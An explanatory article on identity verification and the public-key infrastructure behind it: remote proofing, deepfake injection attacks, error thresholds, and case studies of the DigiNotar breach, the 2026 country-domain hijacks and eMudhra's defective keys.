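# How AI threatens identity verification, and which defences hold up

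## How people and websites prove who they are

Identity verification means establishing that a person or website is who or what it claims to be. Almost everyone who does it relies on records that someone else made earlier. A bank looks at a passport, the passport office looked at a birth record, and a registrar wrote the birth record from what the parents or the hospital reported. The issuer is the body that creates a document, certificate or credential and vouches for what it says. The relying party is the bank, website or agency that accepts it as proof. Most organisations in the chain are both, as when a passport office relies on the birth register and then issues a passport that the bank relies on.

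The chain does two jobs, identity proofing and authentication. Identity proofing happens at enrolment and establishes that an applicant is the person they claim to be. Authentication happens each time after that and establishes only that the person returning is the one who enrolled. AI affects both, because programs can now generate faces, voices and pictures of documents that once took skill or equipment to fake, and because AI may also help attackers target the issuers. How much this matters depends on what each link in the chain checks.

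### From a birth record to a passport

Suppose a woman named Anna was born in England. A registrar entered her birth in a public register and gave her parents a certificate. The registrar vouches that a child with that name was born on that day to those parents, but nothing in the entry connects it to an adult face thirty years later. The certificate is also weak evidence. Specialists call it a "breeder document" because people use it to obtain other documents. An EU project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes breeder documents as much easier to counterfeit than electronic passports.

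HM Passport Office's *Confirming identity checks* (2026), its guidance for staff, requires examiners to satisfy themselves that documents are genuine, have not been tampered with, agree with one another, and date from the time of the event they record. For a birth registered in England or Wales, the examiner can check the details electronically through Life Event Verification. Software compares Anna's photo with the one on any earlier passport record and with photos on a watchlist. The examiner can also ask for a referee, confirm details with the tax authority, or call her to an interview.

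Checking the birth register can expose a forger who invents a birth, but not one who uses a real person's birth record. That forger still has to get past the referee, the interview and the photo comparison. A first-time applicant has no earlier passport photo to compare, so the decision depends more on the referee and the interviewer.

HM Passport Office works on the principle that people usually use higher-value documents to get lower-value ones, and that the higher-value ones are harder to forge. The birth certificate is an exception, because it is poorly protected even though other documents depend on it. According to the CORDIS summary, electronic passports are now so hard to counterfeit that fraudsters concentrate on how they are issued.

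### What a digital signature does

Electronic passports are very hard to counterfeit, mostly because of the mathematics behind their digital signatures. Each passport has a chip that holds a signature together with the details printed on the data page. More than 140 states and other bodies issue these passports, and over a billion are in circulation, according to *ePassport basics* from ICAO, the UN agency that sets passport standards.

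An issuer needs a pair of numbers, called keys, to sign data. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the data. It publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check the signature but not to make one.

In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the issuer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, Anna's bank raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, then divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message. If someone changes the message to "5" but leaves the signature alone, the calculation still gives 4, so the check fails. Signing "5" takes the private key, which an attacker could find by splitting 33 into 3 times 11. That is easy with a number this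 small, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the scheme is secure only as long as nobody can split them.

The issuer computes a short numerical fingerprint of the data and signs that fingerprint. Altering the data changes the fingerprint, so changing even one character on the chip makes the check fail, as ICAO's *ePassport validation roadmap tool basics* explains.

A border officer in another country relies on a chain of trust to know which public key belongs to the British passport office. Each state has one top authority, whose private key signs certificates. A certificate states which public key belongs to whom. The top authority certifies "document signers", whose keys sign the passports. The border system checks the passport against the document signer's certificate, then checks that certificate against the state's top authority. ICAO reports that states commonly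 use a document signer's key for at most three months or 100,000 documents, which limits the damage if the key leaks. States also publish lists of compromised certificates at least every 90 days. Invalidating a certificate or credential like this, before it expires, is called revocation.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. It doesn't show that the passport office was right about Anna, or that the woman holding the passport is Anna. Anyone who steals or works out the private key can sign whatever they like, and every later check will accept it.

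### Opening a bank account by phone

Anna now applies for a bank account on her phone. Banks' rules vary by country but follow much the same pattern. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the process into steps. The service first collects enough information to single out one person. It then confirms that her evidence is genuine and her details are accurate, if possible by checking the records of the body that issued the evidence. Last, it confirms that the applicant is the rightful owner of the evidence. If she passes, the service opens the account and sends a notice to an address it has validated, so that a victim of impersonation has some chance of finding out. The standard no longer accepts answers to questions about personal history, such as a mother's maiden name, as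 proof of ownership.

When the evidence is a passport or identity card and the applicant is at the other end of a phone, the work comes down to a remote check with three parts. ANSSI and BSI's *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, a 2025 paper from the French and German national cybersecurity agencies, sets them out:

- Is the document genuine, unaltered and in the applicant's possession?
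- Does the applicant's face match the picture of the rightful holder?
- Does the face belong to a live person, present now?

An identity check has to confirm that the document is genuine, that the person's face matches the photo on it, and that a live person is present. A thief with a stolen passport could pass the first check, and could pass the second by holding up a photograph of the passport's owner.

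Governments design identity documents mainly for in-person inspection, where an official can feel the raised print, tilt the hologram and put the card under ultraviolet light. ANSSI and BSI point out that a video check cannot adequately test many of these features. It also lets attackers work remotely, hide their identity and easily try again, all at little risk. If Anna's phone reads the chip instead, the bank can check the issuer's signature, and a forged image of a passport will not pass. Both agencies prefer chip reading, although some countries' laws restrict it.

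An attacker can try to fool a camera-based identity check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker holds something false in front of a real camera, such as a mask, a printed photo, a screen playing a video, or a forged card. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images into the data stream in place of what a real camera saw. Liveness detection, called presentation attack detection in standards, is software that tries to tell a live person from a mask or a screen. It looks for signs such as the texture of paper or the edge of a display, which a cleanly injected deepfake may not contain.

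Injection therefore needs its own defences. The service can look for evidence that the images came from a real sensor, examine the media for signs of manipulation, and ask for random movements that a prepared video would not contain. According to NIST, attackers now often combine injection with "increasingly effective and available generative AI tools", and every type of remote proofing is vulnerable in some way, including a video call with trained staff. Comparing faces does not stop an injection, because the attacker will inject a matching face. Liveness detection helps somewhat, because the fake must pass that check too, but NIST does not consider it enough.

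### Why checks make two kinds of mistake

Each of the three parts produces a score, not a certain answer, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be to pass. The false accept rate is the share of forgeries or impostors that a check wrongly passes, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine documents or people that it wrongly refuses.

| Part of the check | A false accept | A false reject |
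|---|---|---|
| Document | A forged or altered document passes | A genuine document fails |
| Face match | An impostor passes as the holder | The real holder fails to match their own picture |
| Liveness | A mask, photo or screen passes as a live person | A live person fails as a suspected fake |

Lowering the false accept rate tends to raise the false reject rate, and vice versa. Suppose a bank tests software that scores documents from 0 to 100 on ten genuine passports and ten forgeries. The genuine passports score 55, 62, 68, 74, 79, 83, 88, 91, 94 and 97, with bad light and worn covers causing the low scores. The forgeries score 12, 20, 27, 33, 41, 48, 57, 64, 71 and 80. If the bank accepts scores of 60 and above, it accepts three forgeries and rejects one genuine passport, so its false accept rate is 30% and its false reject rate is 10%. If it raises the threshold to 75, it accepts only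 one forgery but rejects four genuine passports. To reject every forgery, it would need a threshold above 80, which would also reject half of the genuine passports.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the bank needs a check that separates the two sets of scores more clearly, or another kind of evidence, such as the signature on the chip. Better forgeries bring the two sets of scores closer together. If every forgery scores ten points higher, the bank must either accept more of them or refuse more people like Anna. A false accept rate is therefore incomplete without the false reject rate at the same threshold. The US government has measured both kinds of error in commercial products, and NIST sets limits for some of them.

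### Logging in, and getting back in

Once Anna has her account, the bank relies on its own earlier check of her identity. At each login, it checks only that the person controls something it tied to her at enrolment: a password, a device that produces one-time codes, or a cryptographic key. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) sets three assurance levels, which grade how much confidence a check provides. The middle level requires two different factors, for instance a password and a phone. The guidelines do not count a face or fingerprint as an authenticator by itself and require it to be used with a physical device.

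The strongest logins also use signatures. Anna's phone holds a private key, the bank holds the matching public key, and the phone signs a new challenge each time she logs in. Imitating her face perfectly doesn't help a forger who lacks the phone. He would have a better chance if he stole the phone or tricked her into approving the login.

Or he could claim to have lost the phone. NIST recognises four general ways of recovering an account: a code that Anna saved earlier, a code the service sends to an address on file, a code it sends to a trusted contact, or a repeat of part of the identity proofing. To use the codes, a forger has to find the one Anna saved, take over her email or phone number, or win over her trusted contact. If the service kept a biometric sample or a good copy of her documents, it may repeat only the proofing step that matches the applicant to them. A forger who could never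 have produced Anna's key may then need only to look like her on camera. NIST requires the service to notify the account holder after every recovery, which helps her discover the fraud, but only after it has happened.

A stolen account can also help a thief pass later identity checks. Temoshok and colleagues list control of an online bank account among the ways a person can show that a claimed identity is theirs. A thief who gets into Anna's bank account can therefore use it as a piece of evidence in another application in her name.

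### How a website does the same

When Anna types her bank's address, her browser needs proof that the machine answering belongs to that address, just as the bank needs proof that the customer is Anna. The website's proof is a certificate, which ties its domain name to a public key. An organisation called a certificate authority issues and signs the certificate.

*How It Works*, from the large free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, describes the equivalent of identity proofing for websites. The applicant's software requests a certificate for a domain, and the authority sets a task that only someone who controls the domain should be able to complete, such as placing a particular file on the site. The authority then checks for the file from several points on the internet, because an attacker who can misdirect traffic in one place will find it harder to do so in all of them. If the file is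 there, the authority signs the certificate and records it in public Certificate Transparency logs, where domain owners can find certificates they never requested.

All this establishes is control of a domain. A fraudster who registers a lookalike address can get a perfectly valid certificate for it.

The browser checks the certificate through a chain, as the border officer does. One chain that Let's Encrypt has used runs from the site's certificate to an intermediate certificate named E5, and then to a root named ISRG Root X2. The browser accepts the root because it is on a list that the browser's makers maintain, not because anyone further up vouches for it. The Chrome Root Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes Chrome's list and the conditions for staying on it. Google can remove a certificate authority that breaks its rules, and most copies of Chrome receive the new list within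 about a day of its release.

To impersonate the bank's website, a forger therefore has to deceive a certificate authority about who controls the domain, break into one, or obtain its private key. Any authority on the list will generally do, even one the bank has never dealt with, because most roots can vouch for any domain. Revoking certificates only partly solves the problem. Chrome Root Program notes that an attacker on the local network can block a browser's online query about a certificate, and that some published lists of revoked certificates approach 100 megabytes. By default, Chrome receives a shorter list of revoked authorities and of site certificates revoked for more serious reasons.

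### Three things AI may change

Nearly every attack described so far predates generative AI. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* treats AI as a tool attackers may use to carry out or scale up familiar threats, such as false documents, stolen identities, fake video and automated applications, rather than as a separate type of threat. But "AI makes forgery easier" can mean at least three things, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

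It may mean that the forgeries are better. In the scored passport example, the forged passports would score higher, and the false accept rate would rise at any threshold the bank could accept. This explanation applies to a case if the fake passed a check that an older, cruder fake would have failed.

AI may instead let people with no skill cheaply make forgeries that are only as good as a skilled criminal's. The false accept rate for a given quality of fake would stay the same, but many more people could produce fakes of that quality. The relevant evidence is who carried out the attack, how much they spent and what they needed to know. The same applies to attacks on issuers, where the scarce skill may be breaking into a system or finding a flaw in a key.

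The remaining possibility is that criminals make more attempts. If a check wrongly passes 1% of forgeries, a gang can open about one account with a hundred attempts and about a hundred accounts with ten thousand, provided that nobody notices the repetition. A bank could therefore lose far more money than it did five years ago even if the fakes are no better.

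## DigiNotar, 2011: a certificate authority is breached

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority with about 50 employees. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its network and used its systems to issue certificates for websites the intruder didn't own, including Google's. Someone then used one of those certificates to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month of the public finding out. The attack involved no AI, so it gives a baseline for how an issuer can fail.

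DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold ordinary website certificates and "qualified" certificates, which let people sign documents with the legal force of a handwritten signature. It also issued certificates for PKIoverheid, a programme under the Dutch state's root certificate. Government bodies used PKIoverheid certificates to secure their websites and data links.

Most of the public evidence comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011. The interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), gave the first findings within a week. The final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), gave the full account a year later. The final report and the text of the interim report both date DigiNotar's detection of the break-in to 19 July, but the interim report's timeline gives 19 June, which some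 later accounts repeat.

### From the web servers to the signing keys

On 17 June 2011 the intruder took control of web servers at the edge of DigiNotar's network. These servers ran outdated software with known flaws. From there the intruder moved into the office network, and on 1 July reached the section that held the certificate servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder gained control of all eight certificate servers.

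DigiNotar had protected those servers well against physical break-ins. To enter the room, staff had to pass a set of interlocking doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad. Two people had to approve each normal request for a certificate. But Prins found strong indications that the servers were reachable over the network from the company's management computers, and a single administrator's login gave access to all of them.

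The private keys were kept in a separate security device. Once an employee had activated a key with a smart card and a PIN, the certificate servers could use the device to sign things with it. Some keys stayed active all the time so that the servers could automatically sign regular lists of revoked certificates. The intruder could therefore use an active key by controlling a server that had access to it, without stealing the key itself.

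The intruder first tried to issue rogue certificates on 2 July and failed. The first success came on 10 July, and by midnight the intruder had issued 283. Another 124 followed on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July, although DigiNotar said it had by then taken steps to stop the last batch getting out.

### What DigiNotar found, and what it missed

DigiNotar had an automatic daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with the orders in its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it flagged certificates that nobody had ordered.

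DigiNotar revoked the rogue certificates it could find, in batches on 19, 21 and 27 July, and brought in an outside security firm. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed at least one certificate, which covered Google's sites. DigiNotar needed that certificate's serial number to revoke it. The intruder had deleted records from the servers, and the number survived only in a deleted file that Fox-IT later recovered.

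Browsers could check with a DigiNotar server whether a certificate was still valid. Following the standard practice of the time, the server reported a serial number as good unless the company had revoked it, even if the number appeared nowhere in its records. As a result, it reported the false Google certificate as good 654,313 times.

On 28 July the company discovered that someone at an Iranian address had checked one of the rogue certificates. It still didn't tell the Dutch government, although its contract required it to report serious incidents to Logius, the agency that ran PKIoverheid. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the government's audit service, concluded that the problem came to light far too late because DigiNotar hadn't reported it. The company formally reported the break-in to the police on 5 September.

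Mass interception began on 4 August, 16 days after DigiNotar first found rogue certificates. DigiNotar could not revoke a certificate it didn't know about. Browser makers could have blocked that certificate by removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, but they had no reason to while the company kept quiet. DigiNotar may have believed the danger was over, but it was relying on records that the intruder had been able to edit.

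### A warning in one browser

On 28 August (the 27th in some accounts), a user in Iran posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked Gmail because of an invalid certificate. The certificate would have passed the normal checks, but Chrome rejected it because Google had built in an extra check for its own sites, a technique called pinning. Another browser would probably have shown no warning, and neither would Chrome on most other sites with a rogue DigiNotar certificate.

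Germany's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart on 29 August, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening. Google could not have looked for it in Certificate Transparency logs because they did not exist yet.

Google could not have prevented this by choosing a better authority, since almost any listed authority could vouch for its sites. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) reported that hundreds of companies worldwide issued certificates, and a weakness at one of them endangered the customers of all the others. The intruder's certificates carried 53 names, including Facebook, Skype, Twitter, the anonymity network Tor, Microsoft's update service and the CIA. Some copied the names of other certificate authorities' roots, but none of the certificates Fox-IT recovered had the setting needed to issue further certificates.

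### How many certificates and how many victims

Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates, but that is a minimum. The investigators recognised them by their odd names, so they could have missed any with ordinary names. The servers stored their logs locally, where the intruder could alter or delete them. For 198 of the 531, investigators found a log entry but no certificate. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Many of these probably belonged to the missing 198, but software errors could explain some. Hoogstraaten and colleagues judged the true total impossible to verify.

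The software may also have allowed the intruder to copy a genuine certificate, with the same serial number and dates but a different key. If so, even a certificate dated before the break-in might be false. Fox-IT could clear only one of DigiNotar's authorities, which served card payments in shops, because the smart card for its key had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. Everything else from the compromised servers was suspect, which put far more than 531 certificates in doubt.

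The number of victims is estimated from the server that handled validity checks, which received requests about the false Google certificate from 298,140 different internet addresses. This is only a rough guide to the number of people, since a whole office can share one address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never sent these requests. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, though Prins had earlier put Iran's share of the addresses above 99%. A sample of the rest came mainly from services that hide a user's location, which suggests that many of those users were in Iran too. *Analysis of 'Operation Black Tulip'*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cited reports of two months of eavesdropping, but Fox-IT's logs show less than four weeks of mass use.

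To intercept traffic with the certificate, the attacker also had to divert people to a fake version of Google's site, where the certificate made the connection look genuine. That could expose their passwords, stored email and the cookies that kept them logged in. Anyone who controlled a victim's mailbox could then use the "lost password" function at Facebook or Twitter to take over those accounts. Fox-IT could not establish how many mailboxes the attacker opened.

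### Why the Dutch government could not switch the certificates off

On 30 August DigiNotar told the government's emergency team that the break-in affected only the certificates it sold under its own brand. Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates. That night the interior minister told a press conference that he could not guarantee that government websites were reliable, and withdrew the state's trust in DigiNotar. This began what van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, calls the first digital disaster in the Netherlands.

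The state, however, took over DigiNotar's certificate business rather than revoking the government certificates at once, partly to manage an orderly move to other suppliers and partly to stop browser makers from rejecting every certificate under the Dutch state's root. Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, the justice inspectorate's review of the response, describes the dilemma. Many of the certificates secured automatic messages between computers, which might fail if the certificates suddenly stopped working. Officials feared disruption to tax and payments, court documents, benefits, the police, and DigiD, the login that citizens use for public services.

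Dirkx found that the state had no overview of how many DigiNotar certificates each public body held or which processes depended on them, so it did not know exactly what would break without them.

Microsoft planned to release a Windows update on 6 September to block all DigiNotar certificates. After a weekend of talks, it agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands for a week and automatic from 13 September. During that week, Dutch computers without the update might still accept a rogue certificate. DigiNotar had reduced this risk on 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, by changing its validity server to return "revoked" for any serial number missing from its office records. The change did not protect browsers that didn't check the server, and it could not detect a rogue copy of a genuine certificate.

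Each organisation had to arrange its own replacements. The government declared DigiD safe again on 6 September, but lawyers still had about 13,000 certificates to replace later that week. The crisis team decided to form seven groups of specialists to help municipalities. DigiNotar's qualified and government certificates were not all revoked until 28 September, and most of the others lasted until 1 November. The tax service kept some even longer, with extra security measures. Dirkx judged that the country had escaped major disruption, partly through luck, because the news had arrived on a Friday and left a weekend to act.

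He was more critical of the period before the break-in. Public bodies had relied heavily on an accredited private auditor, whose latest report on DigiNotar was from March 2011. Auditors never visited certificate companies unannounced, and the responsible ministry had assumed that DigiNotar kept its systems separate. The Dutch Safety Board, which also investigated, concluded that public managers were far too removed from digital security problems, as Computable reported.

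### How trust was withdrawn

Browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists around 29 August, and most had done so soon after the government's announcement on 3 September. Removing an authority's root has much the same effect as revoking every certificate beneath it, including those nobody has found, but it works only on devices that receive the update. Apple released the update for Macs on 9 September and for iPhones on 13 October.

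Once browsers rejected DigiNotar's certificates, customers had little use for them. On 14 September the Dutch telecoms regulator ended the company's registration as an issuer of qualified signatures. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court declared it bankrupt the next day.

### Was it the same intruder as at Comodo?

Another certificate authority, Comodo, had issued rogue certificates after a breach in March 2011. SecurityWeek describes that attack as far less severe than the one on DigiNotar, and Comodo survived it. A man who called himself ComodoHacker claimed responsibility for both attacks.

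Some of the evidence supports him. Fox-IT found a boastful message in a script on one of DigiNotar's servers. It included a Persian phrase, meaning roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader", that had also appeared after the Comodo break-in. ComodoHacker also published a small program signed with the false Google certificate, which required the certificate's private key. That ties him, or someone he was working with, closely to DigiNotar.

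His link to Comodo is less certain. The press had covered the Comodo hacker's messages in March, so an imitator could have copied the phrase. His stated motive also doesn't quite fit the timeline. He said he had attacked DigiNotar on impulse, on the anniversary of the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995, for which he blamed the Dutch. The first certificates date from the day before that anniversary, but the intruder had been inside the network since 17 June. SecurityWeek overstated the findings when it wrote that Fox-IT had confirmed his claims. Hoogstraaten and colleagues reported the matching phrase and several traces leading to Iran, but named nobody and left open whether the intruder was one person or several.

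They also distinguished the intruder from whoever intercepted the traffic. The two were probably connected, since the first three checks of the Google certificate came from an address that had also contacted DigiNotar's hacked web server. But diverting users across 143 networks was a different task from breaking into a company, and different people may have done them.

ComodoHacker said he had broken into four more authorities. The claim was unproven, but one of them, GlobalSign, stopped issuing certificates while it investigated.

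### What to compare in later cases

The attack took some skill. Prins found well-known hacking tools alongside custom software, some of it amateurish and some very advanced, including a script in a language used only for certificate systems. The intruder took 23 days to get from breaching the first web server to issuing the first fraudulent certificate. AI might shorten that time or let less skilled people carry out a similar attack, but the damage also depended on things that had little to do with the intruder's skill.

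| Question for later cases | Answer at DigiNotar |
|---|---|
| How much depends on a single issuer? | Almost any website, including those of other authorities' customers |
| How soon does the issuer notice? | 32 days after the first access and 9 days after the first rogue certificate |
| Who discovers the harm? | A Gmail user, about 7 weeks after the first rogue certificate |
| How long does replacement take? | About 9 weeks from the user's warning until most certificates were revoked |

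## October 2026: weak authority keys and hijacked country domains

DigiNotar's false Google certificate stayed in use for weeks because nobody outside the company could see that it existed, and the intruder had deleted the company's own record of it. After that breach, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs.

In September 2026 attackers took over the registries of three country domains and obtained valid certificates for Google's sites. In October a researcher showed that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had created eight defective private keys 18 months earlier. Anyone who worked out those keys could have forged a certificate for any website.

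### How Certificate Transparency works

Suppose Anna's bank needs a new certificate for its website.

1. The certificate authority confirms that the bank controls the domain, prepares a nearly finished certificate and submits it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the receipts into the certificate, signs it and sends it to the bank.
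4. When Anna visits the site, her browser checks the receipts along with the authority's signature. Chrome requires at least two, from logs with different operators, and refuses a certificate without them.
5. The bank, or a monitoring service working for it, searches the logs' new entries for the bank's names. If it finds a certificate that the bank never requested, it asks the issuer to revoke it and the browser makers to block it.

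So that an operator can't quietly delete an entry, the log's software computes a fingerprint of every entry, takes a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint covers the whole log. The operator signs and publishes this final fingerprint. Removing an old entry would change it, so anyone who kept yesterday's fingerprint can check that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. To prove that a log of a million certificates contains a particular one, the operator needs to supply only about 20 fingerprints, because halving a million 20 times leaves roughly one.

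Logging forces an attacker who wants a false certificate to work in an ordinary browser to leave a public copy of it, but it doesn't stop an authority from certifying the wrong party. A log accepts any certificate that leads back to a root it recognises, without checking who owns the domain. It returns a receipt within seconds, and browsers will accept the certificate from then on. The bank might notice in minutes or in a week, or never if it isn't looking.

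### Why issuers that followed the rules certified the wrong party

A registry is the organisation that keeps the master records for a domain ending such as .gh. Computers rely on those records when they look up google.com.gh in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. Certificate authorities depend on the same lookup to check that an applicant controls a domain, for instance by asking the applicant to add a line to its DNS records and then looking for it.

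According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), attackers compromised the country domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). They changed authoritative DNS records, which every lookup ultimately relies on, and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. The attacks did not involve Google's own systems.

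Google had no reason to think that the certificate authorities had done anything wrong. The rules require evidence that the applicant controls the domain, and the attackers did control it at the time. The nearest equivalent for Anna's passport would be a forger who alters the birth register, so that an examiner who carefully checks her birth certificate against the register confirms the false entry.

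### What the logs showed

Google didn't name the affected domains, but anyone could look for them in the logs. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) reported 12 certificates for seven Google and YouTube domains. Let's Encrypt issued 11 of them, and another authority, ZeroSSL, issued one.

| Country domain | Google and YouTube certificates | First logged | Revoked |
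|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 2 | 22 September | 26 September |
| .sl | 6 | 25 September | One on 26 September, five on 1 October |
| .as | 4 | 27 September | 1 October |

The false certificates were easy to recognise because every other certificate The Hacker News found for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as, in records going back to at least 10 September, came from Google's own certificate authority. An employee of Let's Encrypt confirmed that Let's Encrypt had issued and revoked certificates for Google and YouTube. The German newsletter Domain Brief read the logs itself and reported the same domains and revocation dates in *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*.

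The news site iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's blocklist and reached a higher count of 32 certificates. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reported this figure and noted that nobody had independently reproduced it. The counts are compatible because The Hacker News searched for only a small set of Google and YouTube names, while iTnews included every organisation. If both are right, the other 20 certificates belonged to other organisations or covered Google names outside the first search. One of those 20 was for a domain associated with another large technology company.

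The count of 32 is probably a minimum, because iTnews could count only certificates that Chrome had already blocked. *Certificati veri per domini falsis* (Fadda, 2026) reports that Google admitted it could not guarantee it had found every victim.

The logs exposed the certificates, but not quickly enough to make them harmless. The ZeroSSL certificate remained valid for 34 hours after it first appeared in a log, and the five Let's Encrypt certificates for .sl names remained valid for more than six and a half days. Both periods were still much shorter than the seven weeks it took for anyone outside DigiNotar to notice the certificates issued there.

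It isn't clear who first noticed the hijacks. Google wrote on 6 October that it had become aware of them the previous week, but the issuers had revoked three of the certificates on 26 September, ten days before the post. Someone else may have reported the hijacks first, or Google's date may have been approximate.

### How Chrome blocked them

Google blocked the certificates for its own domains through CRLSets, the short blocklist that Chrome downloads in the background. It also worked with the issuers to revoke them, which helps people who use other browsers and apps if their software checks for revocation. Google then searched the logs for other victims, found certificates for well-known global brands and widely used online services, and blocked those in Chrome too. This gave those organisations' customers some protection even if the organisations had never looked at a log.

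Google advised domain owners to monitor the logs for every domain they own, and Domain Brief notes that this includes country domains that a company has registered but doesn't use. Google also recommended restrictive CAA records, which are DNS entries that name the authorities allowed to issue certificates for a domain. These can stop an attacker who has found a way to pass an authority's check without controlling the domain's DNS records. But an attacker who controls a domain's authoritative records can change the CAA records too, so they would probably have done little against these hijacks.

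### eMudhra's defective keys

The hijackers had to get a certificate from a working issuer, but a forger with one of eMudhra's keys could have signed certificates without involving an issuer.

Certificate authorities generally use intermediate certificates to sign the certificates of individual websites (Geller, *Weak encryption certificates could have let hackers easily spoof websites*, 2026). Each intermediate has its own private key. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) says that eMudhra generated eight of these keys in April 2025 with too little randomness. Six of the intermediates were for website certificates and two were for code signing, which shows a computer who published a piece of software (EconoTimes, *Chrome and Firefox Block eMudhra Certificates After Key Flaw*, 2026).

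A researcher known as Wayne reported the problem to the browser makers on Saturday 17 October. As proof, Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here" with each of the eight private keys, which only someone who had the keys could do. A public website, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), followed on 20 October.

The company said it had made the keys using a flawed step in its key ceremony, the formal procedure by which an authority generates its most important keys. Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that the error lasted 18 months and that two independent audits missed it. If the written procedure was wrong, staff could have followed it exactly, and an auditor checking their work against it would have found no problem. Testing the finished keys would have been a better check. DigiNotar's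 auditor had likewise reported on that company only three months before its break-in.

*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Ben Cartwright-Cox, director of the network-data service BGP.tools, who suspected that the cause was example code that had slipped into production. *eMudhra*, the incident record kept by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, was still open on 10 November. It lists as related an earlier fault, since fixed, in the signatures on eMudhra's lists of revoked certificates.

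### Four companies block the keys

Google and Mozilla blocked the keys within hours, on a Saturday, and Apple and Microsoft followed over the next three days. Mozilla's timings come from Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, and the other companies' dates come from the disclosure website.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Google receives the report at 18:05 UTC and blocks the keys in Chrome that day |
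| 17 October | Mozilla receives the report at 20:06 UTC and finishes blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59 |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them on its devices |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them on its platforms |

Chrome and Firefox users didn't have to install an update or restart the browser. eMudhra's chairman, V. Srinivasan, said the company had revoked the certificates within 14 hours of discovering the problem.

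Another authority, Sectigo, had cross-signed intermediates, meaning it had issued its own certificates for the same keys. That probably explains why Apple listed 12 certificates for eight keys. Blocking only the certificates that eMudhra had signed would have left a second route to a trusted root. Google avoided this problem by blocking the keys themselves, which blocked every certificate that used them.

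### What the empty logs prove

eMudhra maintained that it had never issued any website or other end-user certificates through the affected authorities, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). If so, any such certificate in the logs would have been a forgery. The disclosure website reported no log entries for the eight intermediates since their creation, and concluded that nobody could have used the keys against browsers that demand receipts, namely Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari.

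That conclusion is sound for those browsers. A forger holding one of these keys could have signed a certificate in secret, but the main browsers would have rejected it without receipts, and getting receipts would have put it in the logs. Certificate Transparency can therefore help detect forged certificates and also keep those without receipts from working in these browsers.

But many other programs make secure connections without requiring receipts, and a forger attacking one of those would have left nothing in the logs. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* says its authors don't know whether anyone did this. The browsers' logging requirement doesn't cover code signing either, so the logs provide no evidence about the other two keys. CERT-In, India's computer emergency team, warned that forged certificates could make malicious software appear to come from a trusted publisher.

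Srinivasan said that the flaw had led to no compromises or data breaches. He may well be right about eMudhra's own systems, but a forger would not have needed access to them, and the company could not have seen an attack on someone else's connection.

In one week after the disclosure, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted about 22,000 attempted connections involving the keys, according to a summary in AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026). The count doesn't show how many attackers or victims there were, and researchers testing their own systems may account for many of the attempts. In about 160 cases, the certificate was for a different name from the one requested, and some of those cases involved the domain names of consumer smart devices. To exploit a forged certificate, an attacker would also have had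 to intercept the connection between the user and the site.

### Software outside the browsers

Revocation protects only programs that check for it. Much software doesn't, and relies on a list of trusted roots that came with the operating system, the programming language or the product itself. Tsai quotes Apple's warning that some command-line programs on Macs don't check Apple's block or whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Those programs needed a new list of trusted roots, which Apple promised in a later update.

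Jackson's advice to the people who maintain such lists depended on what their software could do:

- If it reliably checks revocation, and rejects a certificate when it can't get an answer, they need do nothing.
- If it can block individual intermediates, they should block these at once.
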